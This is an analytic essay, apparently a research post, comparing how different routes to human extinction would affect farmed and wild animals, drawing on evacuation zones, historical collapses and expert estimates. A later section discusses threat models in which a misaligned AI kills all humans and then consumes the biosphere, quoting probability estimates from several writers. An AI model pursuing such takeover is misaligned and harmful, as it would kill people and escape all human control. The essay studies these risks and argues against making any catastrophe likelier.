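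### Chemical plants, dams, oil wells and fires

Chemical plants would leak as pipes corroded and cooling systems failed. When a Sandoz warehouse near Basel burned in 1986, water from the firefighters' hoses washed pesticides into the Rhine and killed eels for about 400 km downstream. River insects came back within a few years. A single plant can affect one town or one river system, and thousands of plants would fail at different times. Reports on past accidents describe local effects well, but nobody has added up the effects of abandoning every plant.

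Most dams would fail over decades or centuries, when floods flowed over the top or blocked gates could no longer open. Mine waste often sits behind weaker dams, which could fail much sooner and release the waste into rivers, poisoning them. The destruction of the Kakhovka dam in Ukraine in June 2023 drowned animals downstream and left fish to die on the floor of a reservoir that had covered more than 2,000 square kilometres. Shumilova and colleagues (2025) warned about toxic metals in the exposed mud but projected that the river would regain about 80% of its natural functions within five years. The harm from a dam failure is confined to its river valley, and migrating fish may later benefit because they can reach their old spawning grounds.

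Many oil wells stop when their pumps lose power, and offshore wells have valves designed to close in an emergency. Corrosion would later open some of these wells. The 2010 Deepwater Horizon blowout leaked oil into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days and, by one estimate, killed 600,000 to 800,000 birds near the coast. Without people to cap it, a similar well might flow for years. Tankers and storage tanks would also rust through. The damage would be regional and mainly coastal, but no one has a good estimate of how many wells would leak.

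Fires could affect the largest areas in the first year. With no firefighters, a fire started by a gas leak or lightning could burn much of a city. The Australian bushfires of 2019 and 2020 killed or displaced nearly 3 billion native vertebrates, mostly reptiles, according to an estimate for WWF-Australia. However, people start most wildfires in some countries. In the United States, they started 84% of the wildfires that agencies recorded from 1992 to 2012. Fewer fires would start after human extinction, but those that did would burn longer, and it isn't clear which effect would be larger.

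City fires would probably not cause a nuclear winter. They would break out over months, and few would produce a smoke column strong enough to reach the stratosphere. In 1991 more than 600 Kuwaiti oil wells burned for months, but their soot stayed in the lower atmosphere, where it darkened and cooled the region without noticeably cooling the rest of the world.

The particles that reflect sunlight in coal and oil pollution would fall out of the air within weeks, and the Earth would then warm by perhaps a few tenths of a degree. The carbon dioxide people had already released would stay in the air for centuries and continue to affect animals.

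All of these estimates come from accidents in which people intervened. Soviet crews put out the fire at Chernobyl and covered the reactor, and engineers capped the well in the Gulf. Similar accidents with no one left to respond would be worse, though their effects would still be mostly local.

### Harms that would stop

Fishing kills more vertebrates than anything else people are known to do, and it would stop almost at once. According to Fishcount, people catch one to two trillion wild fish each year, and about half of them become fishmeal and oil. Lost nets would keep catching some fish for years.

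Fishing stopped over large parts of the North Sea during the Second World War, and Beare and colleagues (2010) found more older cod, haddock and whiting afterwards in old survey data. Without fishing, stocks could recover in many places, since only 62.4% of those assessed are now at sustainable levels, according to MSC (2026), which certifies fisheries. But a recovery in large fish might not increase the total number of fish. Jo's essay notes that fishing may have increased fish numbers, probably because people remove predators that eat smaller fish.

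The slaughter of land animals would end on the first day, though animals would still die from neglect. Factory farming would also end, and no one could restart it unless another intelligent species evolved.

Hunting greatly reduces the numbers of animals people like to eat. Benítez-López and colleagues (2017) combined 176 studies from the tropics and found 83% fewer mammals and 58% fewer birds in hunted areas than in similar unhunted ones. The gap was widest near roads and towns. Without people, the populations of many large mammals could therefore grow several times over, but these mammals are a tiny share of all animals.

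Traffic kills between 89 and 340 million birds a year in the United States alone, by one estimate. Windows kill more, and they would stay in place until the buildings fell down. Cats kill even more, at 1.3 to 4 billion birds a year. Ownerless cats do most of this killing, and they would keep hunting. Invasive rats would also do more damage on islands where people now trap or poison them.

The effect of ending pesticide use is harder to estimate. Farmers spray more than 3 million tonnes a year, and some of the chemicals last for years in soil. Hallmann and colleagues (2017) found that the weight of flying insects caught in 63 German nature reserves fell by 76% over 27 years, but could not determine the cause. Pesticides are one of several possible causes, and there is no global count of the insects they kill.

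The change in land use would last longest. Farms and pastures cover about 48 million square kilometres, roughly a third of the Earth's land, and people would no longer clear more. Poorter and colleagues (2021) studied regrowth on abandoned tropical farmland at 77 sites. After 20 years, the new forests averaged 78% of old-growth levels across 12 measures. Soil recovered within a decade, but the mix of tree species took more than a century. Animals that live in crops, such as skylarks and field mice, would lose habitat, and pests and farmed animals would lose the yearly grain crop they now eat.

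### Chernobyl and Fukushima

About 116,000 people left the area around Chernobyl in 1986. Deryabina and colleagues (2015) studied the Belarusian part, about 2,165 square kilometres. Helicopter counts showed elk, roe deer and wild boar increasing in the first ten years. Later, the team counted animal tracks in the snow along 35 routes totalling 315 km. Elk, deer and boar were about as plentiful as in four uncontaminated nature reserves, and wolves were more than seven times as plentiful. The number of tracks did not depend on the level of radiation.

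Anders Møller and Timothy Mousseau have reported the opposite pattern at hundreds of sites around Chernobyl, where they counted fewer birds, insects and spiders in places with higher radiation. Other researchers have questioned how they estimated the doses and allowed for differences in habitat. Both results could be partly right, since radiation might reduce numbers at the most contaminated spots while animals across the zone as a whole still benefit from the absence of people.

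Nearly all the evidence from Chernobyl is about large mammals and birds. The track counts also compare the zone with reserves, not with the farms and villages that were there before. And people never left entirely, since guards, scientists and thousands of workers have remained, fighting fires and feeding stray dogs.

Wild boar became more numerous in the roughly 1,150 square kilometres evacuated around Fukushima, according to *Introgression dynamics from invasive pigs into wild boar*. Lyons and colleagues (2020) put cameras at 106 sites in the uninhabited area, the area with restricted access and the area where people had stayed. Over half of the 46,000 boar photographs came from the uninhabited area, and raccoons, martens and macaques also appeared more often there. The Japanese serow, a goat-like animal, was more common where people lived, possibly because it avoided the boar.

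A camera can photograph the same boar many times, so these photographs measure boar activity better than they measure population size. The study also had no survey from before the accident. Another camera study, *Increased abundance of a common scavenger affects allocation of carrion*, compared the zone with a similar inhabited area more than 18 km to the north. It found that one scavenger was more abundant in the zone, but that scavengers there removed carcasses no more efficiently. An increase in one species therefore doesn't necessarily change how an ecosystem works.

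### The Korean demilitarised zone

A demilitarized zone about 250 km long and 4 km wide has separated North and South Korea since 1953. South Korea's National Institute of Ecology reported in 2018 that the zone and the restricted land beside it contained 5,929 species. Of these, 101 were endangered, over a third of the country's endangered species.

The list doesn't show whether animals are more plentiful there than before the war. Soldiers also patrol the zone, clear vegetation, sometimes start fires and have laid huge numbers of mines. Some of the zone's most famous animals depend on farming. Red-crowned cranes winter near the zone and eat spilled grain in rice fields, so they might become less common if the farmers disappeared.

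Wildlife has persisted in the zone for 70 years with few people around, but the zone is too narrow for us to learn from it how large predators with huge territories would fare.

### The lockdowns of 2020

The COVID-19 lockdowns covered far more of the world but lasted only weeks or months. Tucker and colleagues (2023) compared GPS-collar data from 2,300 land mammals of 43 species in spring 2020 with data from the same period a year earlier. Under strict lockdowns, the longest distances animals covered in ten days increased by 73%, and animals were 36% closer to roads. Responses varied a lot between species and places.

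Bíl and colleagues (2021) compared records of collisions between vehicles and wild animals in 11 countries. Collisions fell by up to about 40% in some countries and hardly changed in others. Human extinction would reduce roadkill more, because traffic would stop altogether.

People can also protect animals by being present. On the Swedish island of Stora Karlsö, tourists normally keep white-tailed eagles away from a colony of guillemots. When tourists were absent in 2020, Hentati-Sundberg and colleagues (2021) saw seven times as many eagles, and the guillemots raised 26% fewer chicks than usual. Other birds took eggs when the eagles frightened the parents away, although the eagles weren't eating the guillemots themselves.

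The lockdowns are good evidence about animal behaviour but were too short to reveal much about population size, since few mammals can multiply in two months. They also didn't stop farms, slaughterhouses and fishing boats from operating in most places.

### The Americas after 1492

In the Americas, European diseases, war and slavery emptied much larger areas than any modern evacuation has. Koch and colleagues (2019) combined 119 regional population estimates and concluded that about 56 million people had died by 1600. They calculated that about 560,000 square kilometres of farmland went out of use, an area about the size of France, and that the plants that regrew there took enough carbon dioxide from the air to help cool the Earth.

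Bush and colleagues (2021) studied pollen in lake sediments from 39 Amazon sites and found that forest at many of them had started to recover 300 to 600 years before Europeans arrived. Less new forest may therefore have grown after 1492 than Koch and colleagues estimated.

Evidence about animals is thinner still. Martin and Szuter (1999) used the journals Lewis and Clark kept while crossing North America between 1804 and 1806 to map where the explorers saw game. Bison, elk and deer were plentiful in the lands between warring peoples and scarce where people lived, roughly as expected if hunting had kept numbers down. Genetic evidence suggests that passenger pigeons had been abundant for at least 20,000 years before the nineteenth century, although some writers have attributed their enormous flocks in that century to the loss of Native American hunters and farmers.

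The population collapse in the Americas after European contact is the best historical comparison for scale and duration, but millions of people survived, and Europeans brought cattle, horses, pigs and rats that spread across both continents. Nobody counted wild animals before or after the collapse.

### How much wild populations might grow

Researchers in all of these places looked mainly at mammals and birds. Their findings support a guess that large hunted mammals would become several times as numerous within decades, but are little help in estimating changes in fish or arthropods. For wild animals overall, Jo cites a very cautious suggestion by Brian Tomasik, who writes about animal suffering, that people may have reduced numbers by 5% or 10%. If that is right and the whole loss is reversible, numbers would rise by about 5% to 11% after a quiet extinction. But nobody has good data on whether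 people have made the smallest animals more or less common, so total numbers could even fall.

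## Comparing the routes and allowing for what an AI does afterwards

Every sudden route to human extinction would kill most farmed animals, but the routes differ enormously in their effects on wild ones. In the table, "guess" marks a figure based on reasoning about diet, shelter or host range that no study has checked. Each row describes a catastrophe severe enough to kill all humans, so the nuclear winter is at least as dark as one caused by 150 Tg of soot. Pathogens have two rows because mirror bacteria might behave very differently from any virus.

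| Route | Farmed land animals killed | Wild animals killed | Species loss | Recovery time | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear winter | 27 to 31 billion (guess) | 40% to 90% of birds and mammals (guess), 20% or more of fish | 15% to 70% | Decades for most populations | Good on climate, disputed on soot, poor on land animals |
| Ordinary pathogen with many hosts | 24 to 30 billion (guess) | Most great apes, up to 10% of birds (guess), no fish | Under 5% (guess) | Decades, or centuries if the disease persists | Good on past epizootics, none of which threatened all humans |
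| Mirror bacteria | At least 24 billion (guess) | Unknown, possibly most | Unknown | Possibly never | Theory and a few laboratory tests |
| Ecosystem disruption by extreme heat | Nearly all 31 billion (guess) | About 90% of birds and most fish (guess) | 80% at sea, 97% on land | 1,000 to 5 million years | Good on species in the fossil record, poor on numbers of animals |
| Quiet targeted extinction | 24 to 27 billion (guess), or very few if people are sterilised | Local deaths, then perhaps a rise of 5% to 11% (guess) | About 2% (guess) | Years to decades near accidents | Fair on large mammals, poor on everything else |

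The number of farmed animals killed would differ little between routes, except with sterilisation, because it is so slow. About 24 billion of the 31 billion would die in any sudden human extinction, and a harsher route could add at most the 7 billion or so, mostly outdoors, that might otherwise have survived.

The species figures for heat come from the end of the Permian period. Kaiho estimates that 80% of species in the sea and 97% of those on land died out then, and that the forests disappeared completely. For the milder warming of 56 million years ago, which forests survived, Kaiho estimates that less than 10% of species died out. The table uses the Permian figures because people would survive a warming like the milder one.

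The 2% for a quiet extinction is the least certain number in the table. It allows for rare species that now depend on rangers, captive breeding or rat control, and for the warming already under way. It could easily be 1% or 5%.

### How the ranking depends on what counts

| What a person counts | Most harm | Next | Next | Least harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths of animals alive now | Extreme heat | Nuclear winter | Ordinary pathogen | Quiet extinction |
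| Species lost | Extreme heat | Nuclear winter | Ordinary pathogen | Quiet extinction |
| Future animal-years, as good | Extreme heat | Nuclear winter | Ordinary pathogen | Quiet extinction |
| Future animal-years, as bad | Quiet extinction | Ordinary pathogen | Nuclear winter | Extreme heat |

Mirror bacteria are missing because they could rank almost anywhere. The top three rows give the same order but with gaps of different sizes, and those sizes matter more than the order for deciding how much effort each risk deserves.

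There are 130 to 180 billion wild land mammals and birds. If only land mammals and birds count, a nuclear winter that killed 70% of the wild ones and nearly all the farmed ones would cause about 120 to 155 billion deaths, roughly five times as many as a quiet extinction. Extreme heat would kill perhaps a quarter more than the nuclear winter. Counting fish would greatly widen the gap between the nuclear winter and the quiet extinction, because a 20% fall among 10 trillion wild fish is 2 trillion deaths, several times the number of farmed animals of all kinds, including shrimp. Fishing and slaughter would stop under every route, so the lives saved that way don't affect the ranking, although hungry people would keep fishing for some time in a nuclear winter.

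Counting species makes an ordinary pathogen look almost harmless. If the pathogen wiped out every great ape other than humans, the world would lose seven of about 6,500 mammal species, or 0.1%. Many people who care about species would find that figure far too low for the loss of our closest relatives, which suggests that they don't weight all species equally.

The harm differs most between routes if future animal-years are counted as good. The loss then ranges from about 600 billion bird-years for a severe nuclear winter to 50 trillion for a thousand years of extreme heat. A pathogen that persists can cause a greater loss than the nuclear winter.

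On this view, human extinction can also come out better for birds than human survival, which is an uncomfortable result. If bird numbers settled 5% higher without people, the low end of the guess for wild animals in general, there would be 2.5 billion extra bird-years every year. That would make up for the nuclear winter's loss after 240 years, and for the loss from a thousand years of extreme heat after 20,000 years. The 5% is close to a pure guess, and the calculation leaves out everything people lose and anything they might one day do for animals. But it shows that in a total over the far future, a small lasting gain can outweigh the losses from the catastrophe itself.

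The ranking of the routes reverses for someone who counts each year of wild animal life as bad. *Long-Run Human Impact On Wild Animal Suffering*, a Substack essay, takes this view because it holds that most wild lives are bad. It treats the pain of a die-off as minor compared with a lasting fall in animal numbers, so a mass extinction looks like a gain.

The essay's evidence that animal numbers would stay low is weaker than it looks. It cites a 13-million-year fossil record of tiny plankton, in which communities stayed unusually unstable for 1.8 million years after the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and a statement that the number of species took 10 million years to recover. Neither measures how many animals there were. The essay notes that the survivors of mass extinctions tend to be small and breed fast, which might increase animal numbers. It argues that the loss of plant growth would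 matter more, partly because rainforests hold more arthropods than deserts do. This is plausible, but the essay's ranking of habitats by arthropod numbers came from ChatGPT.

### Whether an AI would leave any animals alive

All of these figures depend on the assumption that nobody controls the Earth afterwards. An AI that had killed everyone and could keep itself running might use the land for its own purposes, and then the state of the forests just after the last human died would be little help in predicting their future.

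Jo polled people on whether the next existential catastrophe would more likely than not end all animal sentience, even temporarily. One respondent, Michael Dickens, put the chance that such a catastrophe would come from AI at about 90%, and the chance that an AI that killed all humans would also kill all sentient animals at about 80%. Dickens noted that animals might survive because they are less likely than people to get in the AI's way, but that they are also made of atoms the AI could use for something else.

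Multiplying the two numbers gives 72%, assuming every AI catastrophe kills all humans. But David Denkenberger replied that an AI might take power from people and leave them at least as well off as now, and that some definitions count this as an existential catastrophe. Dickens agreed that such an AI would probably not kill all sentient animals and lowered the answer "a bit", without giving a new figure. If a quarter of AI catastrophes were of this kind, the 72% would fall to 54%. If more than about 31% were of this kind, the answer to Jo's question would change from yes to no. The 80% needn't change, because it applies only when the AI has killed all humans.

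For Tyler John, the chance that animals survive depends mainly on how likely the catastrophe is to involve a powerful optimiser, an AI that pursues a goal without limit. The standard example is an AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. John considered two ways animals might survive such an AI. It might take apart Mercury and Venus to build computers around the sun and leave the Earth alone, or it might cover the land in data centres but leave some ocean, where a few strange animals could live on heat from below. John thought this unlikely, because the Earth also contains materials that computers need, and mining carefully around the animals probably wouldn't be the most efficient way to get them. Without a powerful optimiser, John expected some animals to survive, especially in the deep sea.

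Another respondent thought that even a paperclip maximiser would weigh the material it could gain against the effort of getting it. The Moon and the asteroids offer far more material than Pitcairn Island in the South Pacific, so remote islands and deep water might go untouched for a long time. That respondent put the chance that *all* animal sentience would disappear below 50%, but the chance that "over 98%" of it would disappear above 50%. The estimated toll is nearly the same in both cases. They differ mainly in what happens later, since the surviving animals could multiply again if the AI ever left.

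Another reply compared animals to ants. People don't set out to kill ants, and an AI would likewise have no reason to target animals that neither compete with it nor obstruct it. But the analogy weakens the case that animals would be safe, because builders destroy anthills all the time without wanting to kill ants. Most ants are spared because people build on only a small part of the land, and an AI might build on far more.

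The most confident pessimist is the pseudonymous writer plex (2024), who in *If we go extinct due to misaligned AI, at least nature will* gives nature less than a 0.1% chance of surviving if an AI kills all humans. The essay argues that an AI would go on using the sunlight and soil, whereas a nuclear war would leave them free for whatever survives, so that nature might reclaim the cities. It adds that millions of tonnes of rock lie beneath each square metre of the Earth's surface, so an AI that wanted material might dismantle the whole planet.

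In the discussion that followed, Owen Cotton-Barratt put the chance of an AI preserving nature without humans at about 1%. Many people value conservation, so an AI that absorbed human values imperfectly might still value it somewhat, and sparing one planet would take only a tiny fraction of the resources it could expect to own. Such an AI would probably spare some people too, and Cotton-Barratt's estimate for nature rises to tens of percentage points if a few humans remain. Ryan Greenblatt similarly argued that an AI that was even slightly kind might not kill everyone, and that any survivors with a few resources could protect some nature themselves.

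Dickens's 80% leaves a one in five chance that at least some animals survive, about 200 times the chance that plex gives nature of surviving. Part of the difference arises because the two estimates address different questions. A few worms at a hydrothermal vent would count as survivors for Dickens but hardly as nature for plex. The rest of the difference is a matter of judgement, and none of these numbers comes from a model. They all concern an AI that can sustain itself, so they don't cover the case in Jo's essay of an AI that kills everyone and then breaks down.

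A symposium on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2025 discussed three toy catastrophes:

- A biological catastrophe, possibly caused by AI, kills all humans and mostly spares animals.
- An AI takes over and turns everything into something else.
- Humans stay alive but lose control over the future.

One commenter suggested looking for ways to make the world persistently better for wild animals after a biological extinction. Another thought most of the value of that future depended on whether a species capable of technology would evolve again, which they considered more likely than not. Someone then asked about leaving that species the complete works of the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who argued that animal suffering matters, and a rugged solar-powered laptop with a language model to help with the English. The reply was that this might be worth one person's time. A more basic objection was that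 a world with animals and no people is unlikely in the near future, because the risk of extinction from biology alone is fairly low.

The biological case and the AI takeover, which the toy scenarios treat separately, can be parts of one event, as they are in *AI 2027*. An AI could kill humans with a biological weapon that leaves animals unharmed, but nearly all the animals could still die a year or two later because of what the AI does next.

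### Adding the aftermath to the estimate

Let L be the share of species that a route wipes out by itself, and q the probability that an AI later destroys the rest of the biosphere. Then:

Expected loss = q + (1 − q) × L

Suppose a nuclear war destroys 40% of species and a quiet extinction 2%, a gap of 38 percentage points. If q is the same for both routes, the gap is multiplied by 1 − q. With q at 0.8, as in Dickens's estimate, the expected losses are 88% and 80.4%, and the gap is 7.6 points. At Cotton-Barratt's odds it is about 0.4 points, and at plex's it is 0.04. So for the sake of wild species, someone who shares plex's view and expects an AI to be in charge after any extinction has almost no reason to care how the humans die.

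But q probably isn't the same for every route, because a nuclear war would wreck infrastructure that an AI needs and a disease would not. Suppose, purely for illustration, that q is 0.2 after the war and 0.8 after the quiet extinction.

| | Nuclear war | Quiet extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an AI later destroys the biosphere (q) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Species lost if it doesn't (L) | 40% | 2% |
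| Expected species loss | 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.40 = 52% | 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.02 = about 80% |

The quiet route now does more harm than the war. With the war's figures fixed, the quiet route is worse whenever its own q is above about 51%. If the war made a later takeover of the planet impossible, that threshold would fall to 39%. The threshold is higher for extreme heat. If the heat destroyed 90% of species, the quiet route would need a q of about 90% to do as much harm, even if no AI survived the heat.

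The result depends on who or what caused the extinction. If a terrorist group released the disease and no AI could maintain itself, the machines would stop and q would be low. With q at 0.02, the quiet route's expected loss is only 4%. A high q is plausible mainly if an AI caused the extinction or was ready to take over.

Wrecked infrastructure may also hinder an AI less than 0.2 implies. An AI that started a war on purpose would presumably have protected what it needed first. One that survived by luck, with a few robots and a working power plant, could take a century to rebuild and still take over the whole planet.

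An AI might also destroy only part of the wild. Suppose it had a slight preference for conservation and kept 5% of wild land as a reserve. By a common rule of thumb in ecology, the number of species an area can hold rises with roughly the fourth root of its size. The reserve would keep 0.05^0.25, or 47%, of the species, but only about 5% of the animals. The loss would be about as bad as the war's expected loss of 52% if measured in species, but close to total if measured in animals.

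The aftermath affects the four rankings differently. Unless the AI expands quickly, it hardly matters to a person who counts only animals alive now, because most wild birds would die of something else within a few years. For a person who counts future animal-years as good, a q of 0.8 can move the quiet route from least harmful to second worst. For a person who counts them as bad, the quiet route would no longer be the worst if animal numbers followed the same pattern as species survival. In the example, 48% of species survive in expectation after the war but only 20% after the quiet extinction.

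That last result holds only if whatever replaces the animals doesn't suffer. Pilz, Bergman and colleagues, who carried out the red-team exercise of 2022, point out that a misaligned AI might create sentient tools that suffer. Brian Tomasik expects most advanced AIs to settle space and spread suffering through the galaxy, and he expects the same of most civilisations under human control. If he is right, the suffering of Earth's wild animals would be a very small part of the total.

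### Whether anyone can act on the comparison

Jo's essay largely accepts the objection that the comparison is useless because nobody will be around to manage a world without people. Jo writes that even if extinction turned out to be better for animals than it seems, this shouldn't particularly affect priorities. Jo still gives some reasons to study the question, such as separating the risks to humans from the risks to all sentient life and getting animal advocates interested in catastrophes. Jo also thinks humans will probably die out before the Earth becomes uninhabitable, even if that takes thousands of years, so the question will matter at some point.

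A better reply is that people can still choose which risks to reduce first. How much the toll on animals should affect that choice depends on how much weight animals get. Suppose that losing every wild species would be w times as bad as losing humanity. With the expected losses from the example, preventing an extinction by war is worth 1 + 0.52w and preventing a quiet one is worth 1 + 0.80w. Preventing the quiet one is worth 3% more if w is 0.1 and 19% more if w is 1. The advantage stays below about 55% however large w is.

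In the literature that ÓhÉigeartaigh reviews, judgements of how likely engineered pathogens are to cause extinction differ by much more than that. For most people the animal toll is therefore a tie-breaker. It decides the ranking only for someone who gives animals enormous weight and expects no AI afterwards. That person would compare 40% with 2% and treat the war as up to 20 times as bad. Farmed animals don't change the ranking much, because preventing extinction by any route keeps the farms running.

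Some precautions would help whatever happens. Vents that open when the power fails would save chickens during an outage caused by an ordinary thunderstorm as well as in a catastrophe, and reactors that cool themselves are worth having for people's safety.

None of this is a case for making any extinction more likely. The simplest reason is that it would mean killing eight billion people, and a calculation that uses invented values of q does not come close to justifying that. The writers who take animal suffering most seriously also give reasons against it that don't depend on how much human lives count.

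Nobody could aim a catastrophe precisely enough to kill every human but spare other life. *Existential risk as common cause* considers a deep ecologist who thinks nature would be better off without humans. That person would have to hope for such a "horrendously narrow event", and would still have to oppose the artificial risks that threaten all life.

A catastrophe would also be far more likely to leave survivors than to kill everyone. Tomasik's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2013) cites a 2008 survey whose median estimates for this century were a 10% chance that nuclear wars would kill over a billion people and a 1% chance that they would cause extinction. By those figures, about nine in ten wars on that scale would leave survivors in a damaged and frightened world. Tomasik thinks such a world would be more prone to conflict and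 to a reckless race to build advanced AI, with less room for compromise between people with different values. That could produce much more suffering than a careful, cooperative future, so even someone who cares only about reducing suffering has a reason to oppose catastrophes.

Tomasik became less sure of this. In a note added in 2015, he wrote that some risks, such as malicious biotechnology, have a real chance of causing complete extinction and not just conflict, and he withdrew his support for efforts to reduce extinction risks other than AI. But declining to work on a risk is very different from raising it. He recommended clearer ways to reduce suffering, such as research on wild animals.

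Human extinction might not bring about what people who think wild animals' lives are bad want. If another species built a civilisation, it could be kinder than ours, but Tomasik thinks it would probably be less compassionate, because humans value compassion unusually highly. *Long-Run Human Impact On Wild Animal Suffering* opposes extinction more directly, arguing that civilisation will keep wild populations smaller than they would otherwise be, as long as it lasts and doesn't take wildlife to other planets. People who worry about wild animal suffering should therefore, on this argument, want humans to survive.

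Pilz and colleagues found the argument less clear-cut, since people may never choose to help wild animals and might spread them to other planets. Konstantin Pilz still favoured survival because an AI that deliberately creates as much value as possible seemed much likelier than one that deliberately creates as much suffering as possible. This is a judgement about the goals of AIs that don't exist yet, and Pilz acknowledged the uncertainty.

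The Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen discussed animal-welfare arguments for human extinction in a podcast interview recorded in December 2025 and published by Qureshi and Wiblin. He takes them seriously but still thinks people should stay committed to humanity's survival. In a separate part of the interview, on how to treat digital minds, he remarks that "extinction is very final". That is also a reason not to gamble on any estimate of what extinction would do for animals, because if people survive and later learn that most wild lives are bad, or good, they can change what they do.
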